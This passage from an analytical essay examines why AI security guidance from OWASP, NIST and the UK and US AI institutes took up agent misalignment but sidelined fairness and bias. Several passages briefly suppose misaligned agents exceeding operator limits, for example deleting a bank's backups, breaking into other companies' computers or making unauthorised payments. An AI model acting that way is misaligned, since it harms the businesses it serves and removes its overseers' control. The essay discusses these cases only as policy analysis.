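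OWASP's sponsors are mostly companies that sell security. In September 2026, OWASP announced that F5 and WitnessAI had become Gold sponsors of its generative AI security project, and that Evoke Security and Mondoo had become Silver sponsors. The project claims more than 30,000 members, but it counts them on LinkedIn. Only hundreds of experts contributed to its 2026 list of risks in language model applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. OWASP requires project leaders to act as individuals, which limits their employers' formal control, but leaders are still aware of their employers' commercial interests.

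### Ready-made procedures

A company that finds a flaw in its software can get a CVE number, release a patch and warn its customers. No process so well established existed for an unfair model or a harmful answer, so people working on these problems borrowed methods from security. Twitter's ethics team copied the bug bounty, and AVID's founders modelled their taxonomy on ATT&CK and ATLAS.

NIST did something similar with AI incidents in 2026, holding a workshop in May that more than 400 people attended. The resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers cyberattacks on AI systems and also harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". One next step is to update SP 800-61, NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents, so a guide for attacks will probably become the starting point for handling accidents too.

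The borrowing is documented, and some of the borrowers explained it themselves. Microsoft, for example, deliberately gave its 2020 matrix a structure that analysts already knew. Convenience may also explain the spread as a whole, a modest inference because it also accounts for what was left out. Procedures designed for single flaws can handle a leaked card number or a deleted database, but they are much less useful for a gap between groups that appears only across hundreds of applications.

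### Competition between professions

Andrew Abbott, an American sociologist, argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, or control over kinds of work. A profession strengthens its claim to the work by diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and treating it. Microsoft's statement in 2020 that securing machine learning "is an infosec problem" reads like such a claim. OWASP made a broader claim in 2025 when it called trustworthiness, rather than security, the real objective of testing.

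However, many security specialists did not want the extra work. The contributor rharang doubted that misinformation belonged on OWASP's list, NVIDIA argued that bias falls outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability, and the CVE Program advises against counting flaws that have no security impact. Twitter's bounty also fits the theory poorly, because an ethics team adopted a security method there, rather than a security team taking on ethics.

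Abbott's account explains more convincingly why security's control over fairness stayed weak. A security team can measure a gap in a bank's approval rates, but it has no remedy for decades of skewed lending and no special authority to choose a fairness measure. It can do much more about a misaligned agent, because monitoring, backups and limits on permissions are already part of its job.

### The urgency of security

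Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered another account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that people turn an issue into a security issue by presenting it as a threat to survival. If an audience accepts that claim, it may also accept measures outside ordinary politics. They called this process securitisation.

None of the catalogues securitised bias in this sense. Germany's BSI came closest with its warning about IT security, but it recommended ordinary management, such as putting specific people in charge of the problem. A weaker version of the theory, that the word "security" merely attracts money and attention, is plausible, but the catalogues contain little direct evidence that anybody chose the word for that reason.

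The theory fits recent government policy better. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump refused to hold back innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and said that advanced AI raises national security considerations that "require coordinated action" across the government. An official who wanted the government to act on an AI problem therefore had a reason to present it as a national security matter, which is easier to do with a cyberattack than with an unfairly refused loan.

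### What vendors gain

Listing more risks can expand the market for security products. Once OWASP lists a risk, customers may ask suppliers how they handle it, and suppliers can advertise products that match the entry. OWASP also runs a directory of AI security products, and it announced the directory's expansion and the new sponsors together.

The announcement also includes statements from five companies that support the project, all focused on agents. WitnessAI's chief executive wrote that the security question had moved "from what a model can say to what a system can do". Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells protection for agents, named Excessive Agency as the risk on which expert opinion and incident records most clearly match. The security company Invicti had named Sensitive Information Disclosure instead. None of the five mentioned bias or misinformation, although misinformation had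 just moved up two places on the list.

This is reasonable evidence that vendors welcome attention to agents, but not that they shaped the list. Misinformation is a poor example of their influence, because it rose in the ranking because of incident records, after practitioners had ranked it low, and Trend Micro, a sponsor, had no finished product for it. Bias has never had its own entry on the list. Commercial interest may therefore explain part of the growth in guidance on agents, but it explains very little about fairness.

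### What a category makes visible

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examines the effects of classification, including those of a catalogue of nursing work. The catalogue named many tasks that hospital records had largely ignored, which allowed nurses to document and count them. It also made it easier for managers to monitor the nurses.

OWASP's list has worked in a similar way. In 2026 the project could sort incidents under Misinformation because that entry already existed, and the count moved it up the list. Unfair decisions had no entry, so no number of them in the same records could have raised unfairness in the ranking. Bowker and Star say little about why anyone adds a category, but they explain why people outside the committees care so much about whether one stays.

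### Britain's AI institute

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute is a government research body that tests advanced models. It does not write standards, but one of its staff has been a co-author of NIST's taxonomy since 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would instead study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

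The government gave several reasons. Kyle wanted to protect people from those who would use AI against them, and he said economic growth depended on public confidence in the technology. In a written statement published by UK Parliament, he added that neither free speech nor "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" was central to the institute's work. Ten days after the announcement, he told a select committee in a letter, also published by UK Parliament (2025), that the change matched public expectations and that others were dealing with bias.

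Critics doubted that others would take up the work. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the concern of Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. A critic quoted by UKAuthority objected that the government had promised to tackle a range of social harms through the AI Security Institute, and that it was now unclear who would do so. The critic also cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that found AI can amplify social and political biases and lead to discrimination. The AI Now Institute, a research group, objected instead to the AI Security Institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military uses of AI. It warned that the most advanced models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

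Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the sentence about bias only described existing practice. But the critics remembered a broader commitment, and the press release promised a "renewed focus", so the institute probably narrowed at least what it was willing to promise.

Kyle's phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" points to a better argument. People disagree about what fairness requires, and experts on weapons and cyberattacks have no special authority to settle the disagreement. That is a reason to make another body responsible for fairness, but doing so helps a person refused a loan by a biased model only if that body has the staff and powers to act.

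### The American institute

On 3 June 2025, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department nevertheless gave the centre mostly security work. It was to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for backdoors in foreign AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. It was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

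The department left bias and fairness out of the centre's tasks but, unlike the British government, did not announce that it was dropping bias.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, described the renaming as a move from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gives a more favourable assessment from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's list of tasks supports the group's view on testing for dangerous capabilities, which clearly continued. It supports Carvao's view on accountability, because the centre was now supposed to be industry's main contact in the government and had no comparable duty towards people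 harmed by AI systems.

### The order to revise NIST's framework

Seven weeks later, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the Commerce Department to have NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework by removing every mention of climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the instruction comes under the subheading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values".

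The plan's stated concern was ideology. The government would buy only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry had long complained of a liberal slant in chatbots. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from an association of privacy professionals, quotes the plan's demand for "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The White House therefore still cared about bias, but its concern was chatbots' political opinions, while NIST's framework mainly addresses differences in how systems treat groups of people.

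The instruction does not match the framework closely. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST's separate 2024 guide to generative AI does cover false information, but the White House did not name that guide. The framework does recommend that organisations prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce. The instruction doesn't mention fairness, harmful bias or discrimination, so its effect depends on how broadly NIST reads it.

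| Reading of the order | What NIST would remove | Would the framework still tell the bank to compare refusals between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Passages on the three named subjects, including workforce diversity | Yes |
| Broader | Also words such as "equity", "equitable" and "inequitable" | Yes, as a check for harmful bias |
| Broadest | Fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI | No |

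The broader reading would require substantial editing, because NIST's summary of the framework warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities", and its account of fairness includes equity. Only the broadest reading would remove fairness entirely.

NIST has not said which reading it will follow. On its website, it repeats the White House's instruction and reports that a revised version is "in progress". It still publishes version 1.0, which includes fairness. The critics' worst fears about the framework have therefore not come true, but under the instruction they still could.

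The procedure has changed as well. NIST wrote the first version of the framework after a public request for information, several workshops and two drafts for comment. In its roadmap, it promised to study organisations' experiences to learn how well the framework worked, and to revise it accordingly. The White House instead specified subjects to delete. NIST had also suggested separate profiles for fields such as hiring, criminal justice and lending. A lending profile could have set out which fairness measures a bank should consider and how to choose between them. In April 2026, NIST proposed a profile on a different subject, critical infrastructure.

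### From AI to SI

The latest change of vocabulary has affected fairness less than the earlier ones did. President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI", except in statutory documents. By the next afternoon, NIST had renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), although the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

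The White House wanted a term that better captured the technology's promise and rapid progress. Giella reports that its order defined SI as everything federal law already called artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Even a simple model that scores loan applications is therefore SI.

This definition may not last. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella was still quoting the original definition in early December. If the new definition covers only very advanced systems, federal guidance on SI could leave out ordinary loan models, which would matter more for fairness than the change of name. California has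 ordered its own agencies to keep using the term AI.

### Why misalignment stayed on the agenda

Misalignment kept more support than fairness under the same American administration. In January 2026, CAISI asked for advice on agents whose own behaviour endangers security. The Action Plan that ordered the deletions from the framework also led to NIST's workshop on incidents, which covered unintended actions. The evidence from Britain is weaker, because every example of a risk in the February 2025 announcement involves someone misusing AI.

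The Commerce Department's preference for "demonstrable risks" doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues had demonstrated racial bias in a health-care algorithm in 2019, and its manufacturer had confirmed the result. Harm from misaligned agents was far less well documented in June 2025.

A better explanation is that misalignment threatens things security agencies already protect. An agent that deletes a bank's backups endangers availability, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has carried out a cyberattack, whatever the reason. Officials could respond to both without deciding what a fair society looks like. They also had precautions to recommend, such as limiting what an agent may access.

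But this explanation is incomplete, since the agencies' interest extends beyond information security. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from an "SI control incident", in which the AI system is the source. For example, an agent might make unauthorised payments or misuse physical machinery.

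An agent's action counts as a control incident only if it breaches limits that the operator has set. This condition is the most likely reason fairness was treated differently. A misaligned agent breaches the limits set by the company that runs it, so the company and the government both want to stop it. An unfair agent may benefit the company. If a bank has told its lending agent not to use postcodes and the agent uses them anyway, the resulting refusals could be a control incident. If the bank gave no such instruction and is pleased that defaults have fallen, the agent has breached no limit, and the rejected applicants have to seek help elsewhere. NIST's definition of misuse has the same limitation, because it also depends on the owner's restrictions.

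Politics also played a part, as the documents show. The British government mentioned bias together with freedom of speech, and the Action Plan placed its instruction under free speech and American values. By 2025, guidance on bias could look like taking sides in a dispute about what people may say, although a loan model that refuses creditworthy applicants has little to do with speech. Misalignment, such as an agent deleting a database, had no such association.

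### Bodies that kept fairness

Most of the documents that covered fairness before 2025 still do, and several new ones cover it too. BSI published its white paper on bias on 24 July 2025, the day after the Action Plan. OWASP released its testing guide that November. ISO/IEC's subcommittee 42 is still responsible for bias, and European committees are drafting a separate standard on it to support the EU's AI Act. In Singapore, IMDA's testing kit includes tests for biased decisions.

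NIST excluded accidental bias from its taxonomy of attacks more than a year before either institute changed its name, so the omission was not part of the reversal.

NIST is a federal agency, so the White House can direct it, but ISO/IEC's texts depend on the votes of many national members, and OWASP's depend on volunteers whom no government appoints. If the next version of NIST's framework leaves fairness out, an American bank that wants guidance on unfair lending can still use version 1.0 or ISO/IEC's report on bias, though following either is voluntary. A bank that offers loans to people in the EU will have less choice, because the law there requires it to check its data.
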